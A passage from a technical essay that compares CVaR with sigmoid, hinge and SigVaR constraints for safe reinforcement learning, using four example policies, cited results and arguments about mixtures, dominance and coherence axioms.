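CVaR also depends on the exceedance probabilities, but in another way. Suppose one plots $P(C > c)$ against $c$. The curve falls from left to right. At a given cost $c$, its height is the exceedance probability. At a given height $u$, its distance from the vertical axis is the value at risk at tolerance $u$. CVaR averages those distances over all heights from 0 to $\alpha$, so it is the area that lies under the curve and below the height $\alpha$, divided by $\alpha$:

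$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\infty \min\{P(C > c),\, \alpha\}\,dc .$$

This formula shows why the two constraints treat tails differently. The designer fixes the weights in both, but an expected test function averages exceedance probabilities with weights over cost levels, while CVaR averages quantiles with weights over probability levels. CVaR gives every cost level equal weight, however high, but caps each exceedance probability at $\alpha$. The sigmoid constraint uses the full exceedance probability but gives almost no weight to cost levels far above the budget.

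Policy 2, which has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest, shows both effects. If the bad episodes become twice as common, the expected sigmoid rises from 0.106 to 0.205. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ stays at 100, because every episode in the worst tenth already had a cost of 100. If the cost of each bad episode doubles instead, CVaR doubles to 200 and the expected sigmoid hardly changes.

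CVaR measures the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, even if that average is only 3. The expected sigmoid measures what fraction of episodes cost about 25 or more, whether that is one in a hundred or all of them.

Because a test function gives each cost a fixed weight, its expected value for a mixture of two policies is the average of their separate values, weighted by how often the mixture uses each policy. A mixture of policies that each satisfy the limit therefore satisfies it too, which CVaR does not guarantee. In the earlier coin-toss example, a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode and another with a cost of 100 in 2.5% of episodes each met a CVaR limit that their mixture violated. Their expected sigmoids are 0.5 and about 0.032, and the mixture's is 0.266, halfway between them.

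In exchange, the designer gives up coherence. Adding a cost of 5 to every episode always raises CVaR by 5, but it raises the expected sigmoid by 0.231 if the episodes cost 20 and by 0.150 if they cost 30. The expected sigmoid is neither an amount of harm nor exactly a probability.

### The four policies and the width of the sigmoid

The third column shows the sigmoid values for the four policies with a width of 5, and the last column shows them with a width of 1.

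| Policy | P(C > 25) | Expected sigmoid, width 5 | Expected sigmoid, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: always 20 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| 2: 100 in 10% | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| 3: 1,000 in 1% | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 4: 26 in 10% | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.073 |

With a risk budget of 0.05 and a sigmoid width of 5, only Policy 3, which has the thousand-unit catastrophes, passes. Policy 1 has the worst score even though its cost never exceeds the cost budget.

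Policy 1 fails because the sigmoid is too wide. The policy's cost of 20 is one width below the budget, where the sigmoid is already 0.269. Policy 1 exceeds every cost level below 20 with probability 1, and those levels carry about 26% of the sigmoid's weight in the integral. The policy would pass at widths below about 1.7, and at a width of 1 it would score only 0.007.

A designer may want the sigmoid to give some weight to episodes that come close to the budget without exceeding it. If the cost signal is noisy, an agent that uses four fifths of its budget in every episode could be a concern. But the designer should then choose the sigmoid's width deliberately, and should not treat the expected sigmoid as a measure of how often the agent goes over budget.

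A large width can make the constraint impossible to satisfy. The sigmoid is slightly above zero at a cost of zero, so a policy that never does any harm still scores $h(0)$. With a cost budget of 25, $h(0)$ is 0.007 at a width of 5, well below a risk budget of 0.05. At a width of 10 it is 0.076, so no policy can meet that risk budget. The same is true at any width above about 8.5.

Above the cost budget, the sigmoid undercounts violations instead. An episode that costs 26 is a violation, but the sigmoid of width 5 counts it as only 0.55 of one. Policy 4 therefore scores 0.061 although it exceeds the cost budget in 10% of episodes. It would satisfy a risk budget of 0.08 at either width in the table, so that risk budget does not limit the violation rate to 8%.

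Conventional optimisation smooths the indicator because the solver needs derivatives, and the indicator's slope is zero everywhere except at the budget, where it is undefined. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the gradient of a violation probability can be estimated without differentiating the indicator. Lu and Yi do this by combining violation indicators on sampled trajectories with likelihood-ratio scores, which record how a change in the policy changes the probability of each trajectory. Smoothing is still useful because a sigmoid distinguishes a harmless episode from one with a cost of 24, while the indicator is 0 for both.

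### A sigmoid that bounds the exceedance probability

Doubling the plain sigmoid repairs the undercount. Whenever the cost is above $d$, the sigmoid is above one half, so $2h(C)$ is above 1. Elsewhere it is at least 0. It follows that

$$P(C > d) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}[h(C)] .$$

To guarantee a violation rate of at most 5%, the designer has to set the risk budget at 0.025, which Policy 3 still meets. The bound is loose, however, because doubling the sigmoid also doubles the penalty for near misses. Policy 1 has a bound of 0.538 even though its probability of violation is zero.

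Cao and Zavala (2020), in *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs*, give a better function. With $z = C - d$ for the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, it is

$$\psi(z) = \left[\frac{2(1+\mu)}{\mu + e^{-\tau z}} - 1\right]_+ ,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values by zero, and $\mu$ and $\tau$ are positive parameters. They call the matching risk measure SigVaR, short for sigmoidal value at risk.

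The proof that this function is conservative, meaning that it never understates the violation rate, takes a few lines. If $z \ge 0$, then $e^{-\tau z} \le 1$ and the denominator is at most $\mu + 1$. The fraction is then at least 2, and $\psi(z)$ is at least 1. If $z < 0$, the bracket with its plus sign keeps $\psi(z)$ at 0 or above. So $\psi(z)$ is never smaller than the indicator of a violation, and averaging over episodes gives

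$$P(C > d) \le \mathbb{E}[\psi(C - d)] .$$

Any policy with $\mathbb{E}[\psi(C-d)] \le \varepsilon$ thus satisfies the chance constraint with tolerance $\varepsilon$. Nothing in the argument depends on the distribution of costs.

| Policy | P(C > 25) | Twice the plain sigmoid, width 5 | SigVaR function, μ = 1, τ = 1 | SigVaR function, μ = 10, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 0 |
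| 2 | 0.10 | 0.212 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.19 | 0.112 |

Policy 1 now scores zero, as it should, because the corrected function is zero whenever the cost is more than $\ln(2+\mu)/\tau$ below the budget. With $\mu = \tau = 1$, that distance is about 1.1. At a risk budget of 0.05, Policies 1 and 3 pass and the other two fail, just as they do under the chance constraint.

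Most of the remaining error comes from the height of the function. Far above the budget, $\psi$ levels off at $1 + 2/\mu$ instead of 1, so each serious violation counts as 3 when $\mu = 1$ and as 1.2 when $\mu = 10$.

Cao and Zavala bound the total error. Suppose that for every $\nu > 0$, at most a share $L\nu$ of episodes have costs between $d - \nu$ and $d$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(C-d)] - P(C > d) \le \frac{L\,\ln(2+\mu)}{\tau} + \frac{2}{\mu} .$$

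The first term covers near misses, which are episodes with costs just below the budget, where $\psi$ has started to rise. The second covers the overcounting of real violations. For a quantity uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with $\mu = 10$ and $\tau = 550$, the bound is about 0.204, of which the second term contributes 0.2. Cao and Zavala observed an error of 0.169. Both terms vanish if $\mu$ and $\tau$ grow together, and they prove that the set of acceptable decisions then expands towards the set that the chance constraint allows.

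The convergence result requires that the cost equal the budget with probability zero, because $\psi(0) = 1$ for every choice of parameters. This condition can easily fail in reinforcement learning. If the cost is a count of unsafe steps and the budget is 25, an episode can cost exactly 25. That episode is within the budget, but $\psi$ is 1 for it, as for a full violation, however large $\mu$ and $\tau$ are. Setting the threshold at 25.5 solves the problem, since no whole number lies between 25 and 25.5.

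### Generating functions

The argument for $\psi$ used only one fact, that the function lies on or above the indicator. Any function with this property gives a safe constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, developed the idea for convex functions. Their generating functions are nonnegative, nondecreasing and convex, equal 1 at zero and exceed 1 beyond it. For any generating function $g$ and any scale $t > 0$,

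$$P(C > d) \le \mathbb{E}\left[g\!\left(\frac{C-d}{t}\right)\right] .$$

Nemirovski and Shapiro show that the hinge $[1 + z]_+$ gives the tightest bound of any convex generating function. A smaller function gives a tighter bound, and a convex function lies above its tangent lines. If $g$ has slope $a$ just to the right of zero, then $g(z) \ge 1 + az$, and since $g$ is also nonnegative, $g(z) \ge [1 + az]_+$. If $a$ is zero, $g$ is at least 1 everywhere and the bound is useless. Otherwise $a$ only changes the scale, which the designer can choose anyway, so the hinge gives a bound at least as tight as $g$ does.

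With $\nu = d - t$, the hinge becomes $(C - \nu)^+/(d - \nu)$, which is 0 up to $\nu$ and reaches 1 at the budget $d$. Requiring its expectation to be at most $\varepsilon$ for some $\nu < d$ gives the CVaR constraint with $\alpha = \varepsilon$, in the form derived earlier from the minimisation formula. The case $\nu = 0$ is Markov's inequality. CVaR is in this sense the tightest convex inner approximation of a chance constraint, a well-known result that *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) repeats.

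*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) compares several generating functions. The hinge gives the Markov bound, the squared hinge gives the Chebyshev bound, and the exponential $e^z$ gives the Chernoff bound, which leads to entropic value at risk. The table below shows the bound from each function at its best scale for Policy 2, whose true violation rate is 0.10. The last row adds the SigVaR function from the table above.

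| Function above the indicator | Bound on P(C > 25) for Policy 2 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.91 |
| Squared hinge | 0.80 |
| Hinge (CVaR) | 0.40 |
| SigVaR function, μ = 10, τ = 1 | 0.12 |

Nemirovski and Shapiro worked with the exponential despite its looseness because, when the uncertainty is a sum of independent parts, the expected exponential can be much easier to calculate than the expected hinge. This advantage matters little when an agent averages over recorded episodes. But Geng and Xie warn that a CVaR constraint computed from samples may not be safe, and they describe the number of samples it needs as unknown.

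The sigmoid can do better than the hinge because it is not convex. A convex function that rises through 1 at the budget has to keep rising at least as steeply, so one very costly episode can use up the allowance for many ordinary violations. A sigmoid levels off, so each episode's effect is limited. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* points out that CVaR-based approximations may become vacuous when the cost can be infinite with positive probability, while the expected value of a bounded function stays finite.

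Giving up convexity is a serious loss when the rest of the problem is convex. *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022) covers a nonconvex problem, planning lane changes for a car whose neighbour may or may not give way. The vehicle dynamics and collision constraints are nonconvex whatever function replaces the indicator, so the paper argues that a convex bound is "of limited value" and uses a scaled sigmoid instead. In its worked example, the CVaR bound overstates the violation rate by a factor of 7, because one unlikely outcome has a large value, while the sigmoid overstates it by a factor of 1.85. The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, where CVaR mostly loses its convexity anyway.

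Cao and Zavala also review an older, piecewise linear relative of the sigmoid, the difference of two hinges. It is 0 up to $d - w$, rises in a straight line to 1 at the budget $d$, and stays at 1. By the integral identity, its expectation is the unweighted average of the exceedance probabilities between $d - w$ and $d$. Each of those is at least $P(C > d)$, so the function is conservative. Unlike $\psi$, it never exceeds 1, but its corners make it awkward for standard solvers.

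### From a CVaR solution to a sigmoid

A sigmoid with badly chosen parameters can be stricter than CVaR. Policy 4 has a CVaR of 23.6 at $\alpha = 0.11$, which is below a limit of 25. With $\mu = \tau = 1$, its SigVaR score is 0.19, which exceeds a risk budget of 0.11.

Cao and Zavala show how to rule this out. They first find the best decision under the CVaR constraint and note its value at risk, $v$, which in general lies below the budget. The hinge that runs from 0 at $v$ to 1 at $d$ has slope $\gamma = 1/(d - v)$. They then take any $\mu$ of at least about 2.5 and set

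$$\tau = \frac{(\mu + 1)\,\gamma}{2} .$$

This value of $\tau$ gives $\psi$ the same slope as the hinge at the budget. The two curves touch there, and Cao and Zavala prove that $\psi$ lies on or below the hinge everywhere else. The CVaR solution therefore also satisfies the SigVaR constraint, so the best solution under SigVaR is at least as good as the CVaR solution. For Policy 4 at $\alpha = 0.11$, the value at risk is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.04. Taking $\mu = 2.5$ gives $\tau = 0.07$ and a score of 0.104, which is below $\alpha$, so the policy satisfies the constraint.

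Under this match, the sigmoid also gives a catastrophe much less weight than the hinge does. If $v$ is 15, an episode with a cost of 100 counts as 8.5 under the hinge and 1.8 under the sigmoid with $\mu = 2.5$.

Their algorithm improves the approximation in stages. After finding the CVaR solution, it solves the problem with $\mu \approx 2.5$, then multiplies $\mu$ by a constant (2 in their experiments), adjusts $\tau$ by the same rule, and starts the next search from the last solution. In theory the result improves at every stage, provided the solver finds the true optimum each time, but for large nonconvex problems it finds only local optima. Going straight to a very steep sigmoid would make the solver unstable, because the first derivative of $\psi$ grows in proportion to $\tau$ and the second in proportion to $\tau^2$.

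Cao and Zavala tried the scheme on four problems. In the simplest, with one variable and 1,000 random scenarios, the final sigmoid left 4% of the gap between the CVaR solution and the exact one at a tolerance of 0.5, but 36% at a smaller tolerance. The other three involved a farmer dividing land among wheat, corn and beets who wants a profit of at least \$50,000 with high probability, a wind turbine that must limit its peak mechanical load, and a flare stack that burns off waste gas and must limit heat radiation at ground level.

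| Problem | Allowed violation rate | Rate under CVaR | Rate under SigVaR | Result under CVaR | Result under SigVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 5% | 2.2% | 4.7% | \$76,455 expected profit | \$85,472 expected profit |
| Wind turbine | 50% | 25.2% | 41.7% | 3.548 MW | 3.865 MW |
| Flare stack | 5% | 2.1% | 4.9% | \$121,170 cost | \$109,488 cost |

In each case, the CVaR solution used about half of the allowed violations, and the sigmoid solution also used most of the rest. For the farmer, the exact solution has an expected profit of \$86,431, so the sigmoid closed about nine tenths of the gap between CVaR and the exact solution before numerical problems prevented further improvement. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) applies SigVaR to constraints that must hold over a given share of time or space. In its disease-control problem, SigVaR also came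 closer than CVaR to the exact solution.

These are gains only if the designer really wants the chance constraint. Cao and Zavala describe CVaR as too conservative because it permits fewer violations than the tolerance allows, but some of that caution limits the size of violations, and the sigmoid barely changes with size. In their own turbine problem, the load may exceed 60 meganewton-metres in half the scenarios, but a separate rule prohibits it from ever exceeding 200.

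The turbine example is also the least encouraging one for rare harms. When Cao and Zavala lowered the allowed violation rate from 50% to 5%, the CVaR solution produced 3.5 MW, the same as a solution that permitted no violations, and SigVaR could not improve on it. There were only 230 wind scenarios, so a 5% rate allowed at most 11 violations.

At the 50% tolerance they also tested an older smooth sigmoid with ten hand-picked widths. The five widest made the constraint impossible to satisfy, and the solver failed on the narrowest. The best of the remaining four produced 3.749 MW, more than CVaR but less than the sigmoid whose parameters came from the CVaR solution.

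## When do the two constraints disagree, and which is right?

In the table below, the cost budget is 25 for the mean and for CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and the risk budget is 0.05 for the exceedance probability and for sigmoids of two widths.

| Policy | Mean | P(C > 25) | CVaR | Sigmoid, width 5 | Sigmoid, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: always 20 | 20, pass | 0, pass | 20, pass | 0.269, fail | 0.007, pass |
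| 2: 100 in 10% | 10, pass | 0.10, fail | 100, fail | 0.106, fail | 0.100, fail |
| 3: 1,000 in 1% | 10, pass | 0.01, pass | 100, fail | 0.017, pass | 0.010, pass |
| 4: 26 in 10% | 2.6, pass | 0.10, fail | 26, fail | 0.061, fail | 0.073, fail |

CVaR and the wide sigmoid give opposite results for Policies 1 and 3. For Policy 1, this happens because the sigmoid is wide, and the narrow sigmoid gives the same result as CVaR.

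Narrowing the sigmoid does not make the constraint reject Policy 3. The sigmoid never exceeds 1, so 1% of episodes can add at most 0.01 to its expected value, however much those episodes cost. A stricter risk budget would reject the policy. With a width of 1 and a risk budget of 0.008, the sigmoid constraint agrees with CVaR on all four policies. But it also rejects a policy that costs 40 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, which has a CVaR of only 4. That policy and Policy 3 both score 0.010, so no risk budget can accept one and reject the other.

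CVaR can also be the more lenient of the two. A policy with a cost of 30 in 7% of episodes and zero in the rest has a CVaR of 21, so it passes the CVaR constraint. But it goes over budget more often than a tolerance of 0.05 allows, and it also fails both sigmoid limits.

### Harm beyond the budget

Suppose one policy has a cost of 40 in every episode, and another has a cost of 400 in 10% of episodes and zero in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 40. With a width of 5, the expected sigmoid is 0.953 for the first policy and 0.106 for the second, so only the second would satisfy a risk budget of 0.2. CVaR ranks them in the opposite order, with 40 for the first and 400 for the second.

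The sigmoid flattens out above the budget, so concentrating harm in fewer, worse episodes lowers its average. If an agent is trained with a penalty proportional to the expected sigmoid and starts with a cost of 40 in every episode, switching to the gamble removes almost nine tenths of its penalty.

A similar incentive arises within an episode if the agent can observe its accumulated cost, which designers often supply because the best action can depend on it. Once the cost has reached 60, the sigmoid is 0.9991, and another 100 units of harm add less than 0.001. The agent then has almost no reason to limit further harm unless the reward discourages it. A hinge that bends below 60 keeps rising at the same rate, so the next 100 units add 100.

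Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a starker example for value at risk. Two controllers face three possible disturbances with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The harmless controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3, and the dangerous one has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At a tolerance of 0.3, value at risk is 2 for the harmless controller and 1.99 for the dangerous one, so a robot that minimises it chooses the dangerous controller, with its one-in-five chance of a ten billion cost. CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for the harmless controller and several billion for the dangerous one.

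Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model investors who maximise utility while keeping value at risk within a limit. These investors often hold more in risky assets than investors with no limit, and lose more when losses occur. Basak and Shapiro suggest a rule based on expected loss instead. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* later added sudden jumps in asset prices, which push the investor towards insuring the portfolio and ease the problem. The size of the effect therefore depends on the risks in the environment, and neither model contains a learning agent. But the mechanism applies to optimisers in general, because a constraint that ignores the size of losses beyond a threshold does nothing to discourage larger ones.

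Researchers in safe reinforcement learning disagree about whether this is a fault. McCarthy and colleagues define risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm, so for them a measure of frequency alone is incomplete. *SteinGate* argues instead that once an episode exceeds the budget, the size of the cost matters less than the violation itself. The method divides the episode cost by the budget and clips the result at 1, so costs of 26 and 1,000 both become 1. Clipping is more drastic than choosing a sigmoid, because no test function applied afterwards can recover the difference. An exponential penalty, which *SteinGate* lists among the possible test functions, would normally keep growing with cost, but with clipping it stops growing once the cost reaches the budget.

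A designer who wants a bounded function that still reflects severity could choose one that levels off at a higher cost. With a sigmoid centred at 500 with a width of 50, Policy 3 scores 0.010, so a risk budget of 0.001 would reject it. But Policy 2 scores below 0.0001 with the same sigmoid, because a cost of 100 is far below the point where the curve rises.

Several thresholds together can catch both policies. The designer might require

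$$P(C > 25) \le 0.05, \qquad P(C > 100) \le 0.01, \qquad P(C > 500) \le 0.001 .$$

Policy 2 violates the limit at 25, and Policy 3 violates the limit at 500. The scheme still treats all costs above 500 the same, but this matters less if an episode has a maximum possible cost. In the speeding tasks of Tetteh and Fleming, no episode can cost more than 1,000, which is twice the top threshold. The main difficulty with the scheme is choosing a tolerance for each level and then verifying a rate of one in a thousand.

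Another remedy is to add an unbounded term to the sigmoid. A linear term $\kappa C$ makes every further unit of harm count, which gives an agent that is already over budget a reason to limit the damage. But it can't reverse the ranking of the steady policy and the gamble, because both have a mean cost of 40 and the term adds $40\kappa$ to each. A hinge term $\kappa(C-25)^+$ reverses the ranking once $\kappa$ is above about 0.038, because the expected overrun is 15 for the steady policy and 37.5 for the gamble. At that weight, an overrun of 27 units adds about as much as the sigmoid's maximum, so for larger overruns the hinge term makes up most of the total.

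These repairs are unnecessary if the harm is all or nothing. Majumdar and Pavone generally favour CVaR and related risk measures, but they accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle. They object to chance constraints only when the cost can take a range of values.

### Choosing at random between policies

The objection about severity applies to bounded test functions, but not to other test functions such as a fixed hinge or an exponential. The best argument for expected test functions, which holds for all of them, is that a mixture of policies that each satisfy such a limit also satisfies it, as explained earlier. A CVaR limit does not guarantee this.

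Suppose one policy costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, while another costs 10 in every episode. At $\alpha = 0.1$, both have a CVaR of 10. If a coin toss decides which policy runs in each episode, 0.5% of episodes cost 100 and 50% cost 10. The worst 10% of episodes then consists of the 0.5% that cost 100 and another 9.5% that cost 10, so the CVaR is 14.5. A CVaR limit of 10 therefore allows either policy alone but not a coin toss between them.

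Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves that the CVaR of a mixture of policies is never below the weighted average of their separate CVaRs, and that the two are equal if the policies have the same value at risk. The same result holds for spectral risk measures.

This follows from the minimisation formula. For a fixed trial threshold $\nu$, the expression being minimised is an ordinary average over episodes, so its value for the coin toss is halfway between its values for the two policies. But the policies reach their minimum at different thresholds, the risky one at $\nu = 0$ and the steady one at $\nu = 10$, and the coin toss can have only one threshold. The best choice is 10, where the value is 19 for the risky policy and 10 for the steady one, so the value for the coin toss is 14.5.

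Fixing the threshold in advance therefore restores the mixing property. If the designer picks $\nu = 20$, every policy with

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-20)^+\bigr] \le 0.1 \times (25 - 20) = 0.5$$

has a CVaR of at most 25, and so does every mixture of such policies. The constraint still responds to severity, since a hinge never levels off. It does reject some policies that the CVaR limit would allow. A cost of exactly 25 in every episode gives a CVaR of 25, but the expected excess over 20 is 5.

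Mixtures are common in practice, even without coin tosses. A company may run different controllers on different cars, or one controller in both sun and rain. If the company tests each case separately against a CVaR limit, every case can pass while the fleet as a whole violates the limit. If the limit is on an expected test function instead, the fleet meets it whenever every case does.

Majumdar and Pavone construct a sequential version of the problem, in which the CVaR is acceptable in every state the robot could reach at the next step but unacceptable before that step. As in the coin toss, the distribution of costs before the step is a mixture of the distributions after it, but here the randomness comes from the environment. They regard such reversals as irrational and propose applying the risk measure one step at a time, adding each step's risk to the cost of the step before. They acknowledge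 that the resulting number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total cost.

The rise from 10 to 14.5 is not obviously a mistake, since the worst tenth of the mixed episodes does cost 14.5 on average. But the two policies would have produced every one of those episodes anyway, and the mean cost of the mixture is the average of the two means. CVaR rises because the worst tenth now includes episodes that cost 10 alongside the rare catastrophes, instead of episodes that cost nothing. The people exposed to the risk seem to have little reason to mind this change.

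Decision theorists call the underlying principle the independence axiom. In Stefánsson's version, from *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, a person who finds lottery $B$ at least as good as lottery $A$ should also find "$B$ with probability $p$, otherwise $L$" at least as good as "$A$ with probability $p$, otherwise $L$", for any third lottery $L$. Whatever two options have in common should make no difference to the choice between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy this axiom and a few others, such as transitivity, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Ranking policies by an expected test function fits this description, with $-h$ as the utility.

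Mixing the same episodes into two policies, in the same proportion, can change how they rank by CVaR. The two policies in the example tie at 10. Suppose we replace half the episodes of each with episodes of the steady policy. The steady policy's CVaR stays at 10, but the risky one's rises to 14.5, so the steady policy now ranks strictly better.

CVaR also fails a weaker requirement called betweenness, on which a mixture of two equally risky distributions has to be exactly as risky as they are. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014), in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, show how much this requirement demands. Building on earlier work by Stefan Weber, they prove that a convex risk measure which depends only on the distribution and satisfies betweenness must have essentially the form

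$$\rho(C) = \inf\{m : \mathbb{E}[\ell(C - m)] \le 0\}$$

for some nondecreasing loss function $\ell$. In words, the risk is the smallest amount that has to come off every episode's cost before an expected function of cost is acceptable. So for convex measures a designer who insists on betweenness has little choice but to limit an expected function of cost.

One family of measures is both coherent and of this form. Delbaen and colleagues confirm that expectiles are the only coherent measures that are also elicitable, which means that the measure is the value minimising some expected score, so that evaluators can compare forecasts of it. For a cost budget $d$, an expectile limit amounts to

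$$a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-d)^+\bigr] \le (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(d-C)^+\bigr], \qquad a \ge \tfrac12 .$$

The left side of the inequality contains the expected overrun, and the right side contains the expected unused budget. At $a = 0.9$, the expected overrun may be at most a ninth of the expected unused budget. Policies 1 and 4 satisfy this, and Policies 2 and 3 violate it. These are arguably the most sensible results so far, since Policy 4 never goes more than one unit over budget. The weakness is that a policy can offset a catastrophe by leaving budget unused in its other episodes, which increases the right side.

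*The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) replaces the independence axiom with independence over the direct mixing of payments. CVaR fits this theory because it puts weights on probabilities instead of on costs. In the example, directly mixing half of each policy's cost would give a cost of 5 in every episode and another 50 in 1% of them, which has a CVaR of 10. Tselishchev shows that combining positions in this way never gives a higher CVaR than tossing a coin between them, and calls this a principle of diversification. Direct mixing is possible for an investor, who can hold half of each of two assets, but a car has to choose one route, so the coin toss is usually the relevant case for whole policies.

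### What the cost numbers have to mean

CVaR averages costs, so the sizes of the differences between costs must be meaningful, not just their order. Suppose a designer grades each run of a delivery robot by its worst event, with 0 for no injury, 1 for a scratch and 3 for a broken bone. One policy breaks a bone in 2% of runs, and another causes a scratch in 8%. At $\alpha = 0.1$ their CVaRs are 0.6 and 0.8, so the first policy looks safer. If the designer grades a broken bone at 100 instead, the CVaRs become 20 and 0.8, and the second policy looks safer, even though the order of the grades is the same. On either scale, the probability of anything worse than a scratch is 0.02 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

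An exceedance limit thus needs only a meaningful threshold. The sigmoid is an intermediate case. Its width is in cost units, so differences in cost affect the score near the budget but hardly change it far above the budget.

This advantage is smaller than it looks when the episode cost is a sum over steps, as it usually is. Suppose the budget is 25, a graze costs 1 and a collision costs 30. A single collision exceeds the budget, and so do 26 grazes. If the designer had set the cost of a collision at 20, one collision would be within budget. The exceedance limit does not depend on how far an episode goes over budget, but whether the episode goes over still depends on the cost of a collision relative to a graze.

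Majumdar and Pavone recognise the need for meaningful units and assume that all costs are in money. They contrast monetary costs with the more abstract penalties control engineers often use, such as the square of a robot's deviation from its target.

Economists have a way to separate comparisons that depend on units from those that do not, called stochastic dominance. They usually state it for gains, so the version here is turned round for costs. Cost distribution $X$ dominates $Y$ to the first order, meaning that it is at least as safe, if

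$$P(X > c) \le P(Y > c) \quad \text{for every level } c .$$

It dominates to the second order if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X-\nu)^+\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\nu)^+\bigr] \quad \text{for every threshold } \nu ,$$

or equivalently if its CVaR is no higher at any $\alpha$. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the converse is false.

A measure respects a kind of dominance if it never gives the dominating distribution a higher risk. CVaR respects first-order dominance. So does every nondecreasing test function, because its expectation is a constant plus a weighted sum of exceedance probabilities with nonnegative weights. This is a weak requirement, but some popular measures fail it. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same four disturbances. The sum of mean and variance is 3.75 for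 the first controller and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second, even though its cost is higher under one disturbance and never lower.

The same fault can enter through an approximation. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, train agents under an exceedance limit by bounding the probability with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost:

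$$P(C \ge \rho) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\rho - \mu)^2} \quad \text{when } \mu < \rho .$$

With a threshold $\rho$ of 100 and a tolerance of 0.05, a policy whose cost is always 80 passes, since its variance is zero. If the cost drops to 0 in a tenth of the episodes, the policy becomes safer, but the bound rises to 0.42 and the policy fails. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bound is conservative, because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

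The two kinds of constraint can differ on second-order dominance. CVaR respects it, as do convex nondecreasing test functions, but indicators and sigmoids, which are not convex, do not. Delbaen and colleagues give the general rule in terms of utility. They show that monotone measures that depend only on the distribution respect first-order dominance, and that those that are also convex respect second-order dominance.

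| Limit on | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance | Cost differences that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | respected | respected | all |
| Exceedance probability | respected | not respected | only those that cross the threshold |
| Expected sigmoid | respected | not respected | mainly those near the budget |
| Expected hinge, fixed bend | respected | respected | those above the bend |
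| CVaR | respected | respected | those in the tail |
| Mean plus variance | not respected | not respected | all |

The steady cost of 40 dominates the 10% chance of 400 to the second order, yet its expected sigmoid is nine times as high. Among the four example policies, Policy 4 (a cost of 26 in 10% of episodes) dominates Policy 3 (1,000 in 1%) to the second order, because its expected excess over any threshold is lower. But at a limit of 0.05, the exceedance constraint and both sigmoid constraints accept Policy 3 and reject Policy 4. This is probably the strongest evidence in the comparison table against the bounded functions. Dominance can't settle the more conspicuous disagreement, over whether Policy 1 or Policy 3 is acceptable, because neither dominates the other to the first or second order.

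CVaR at a single tail fraction never reverses a second-order dominance ranking, but it can rate two policies equally when one dominates the other. Policy 2, which has a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, dominates Policy 3, yet both have a CVaR of 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

How much a violation of second-order dominance matters again depends on the units. Suppose the designer decides that harm grows with the logarithm of the recorded cost and replaces each cost $c$ with $\ln(1+c)$. The steady policy now has a mean of 3.7 and the gamble a mean of 0.6, so the steady policy no longer dominates. No relabelling that keeps costs in the same order can undo first-order dominance. If the cost is a sum of money or a count of equal injuries, failing to respect second-order dominance is a serious defect. If the cost is an arbitrary severity score, the case against the sigmoid and the case for CVaR are both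 much weaker.

### Axioms from finance

Many researchers would choose between the two constraints by asking whether the risk measure is coherent. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) considers only coherent measures, which it describes as widely used, and selects CVaR because it can distinguish between tail events. Majumdar and Pavone argue more fully that robots should follow axioms as banks do, and note that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to replace value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

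Their argument uses an imaginary Robot Certification Agency. Before anyone deploys a robot, the agency demands a deposit large enough, in its judgement, to cover the costs the robot may cause. If the robot's risk is defined as the size of this deposit, the four coherence axioms are hard to reject. Subadditivity, for example, means that two robots together need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, which is reasonable because one may do well when the other fails.

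Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, their deposits should add up, because combining the costs gives no diversification. Two robots with the same distribution of costs should also need the same deposit. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions.

These averages include the plain mean and the worst case, so the axioms cannot show that the mean constraint is inadequate. Designers looked beyond the mean because of Policy 3, but a certification agency could accept Policy 3 for a deposit of 10 without breaking any of the six axioms. The axioms restrict the form of the measure, but the designer still decides how much weight to put on rare disasters.

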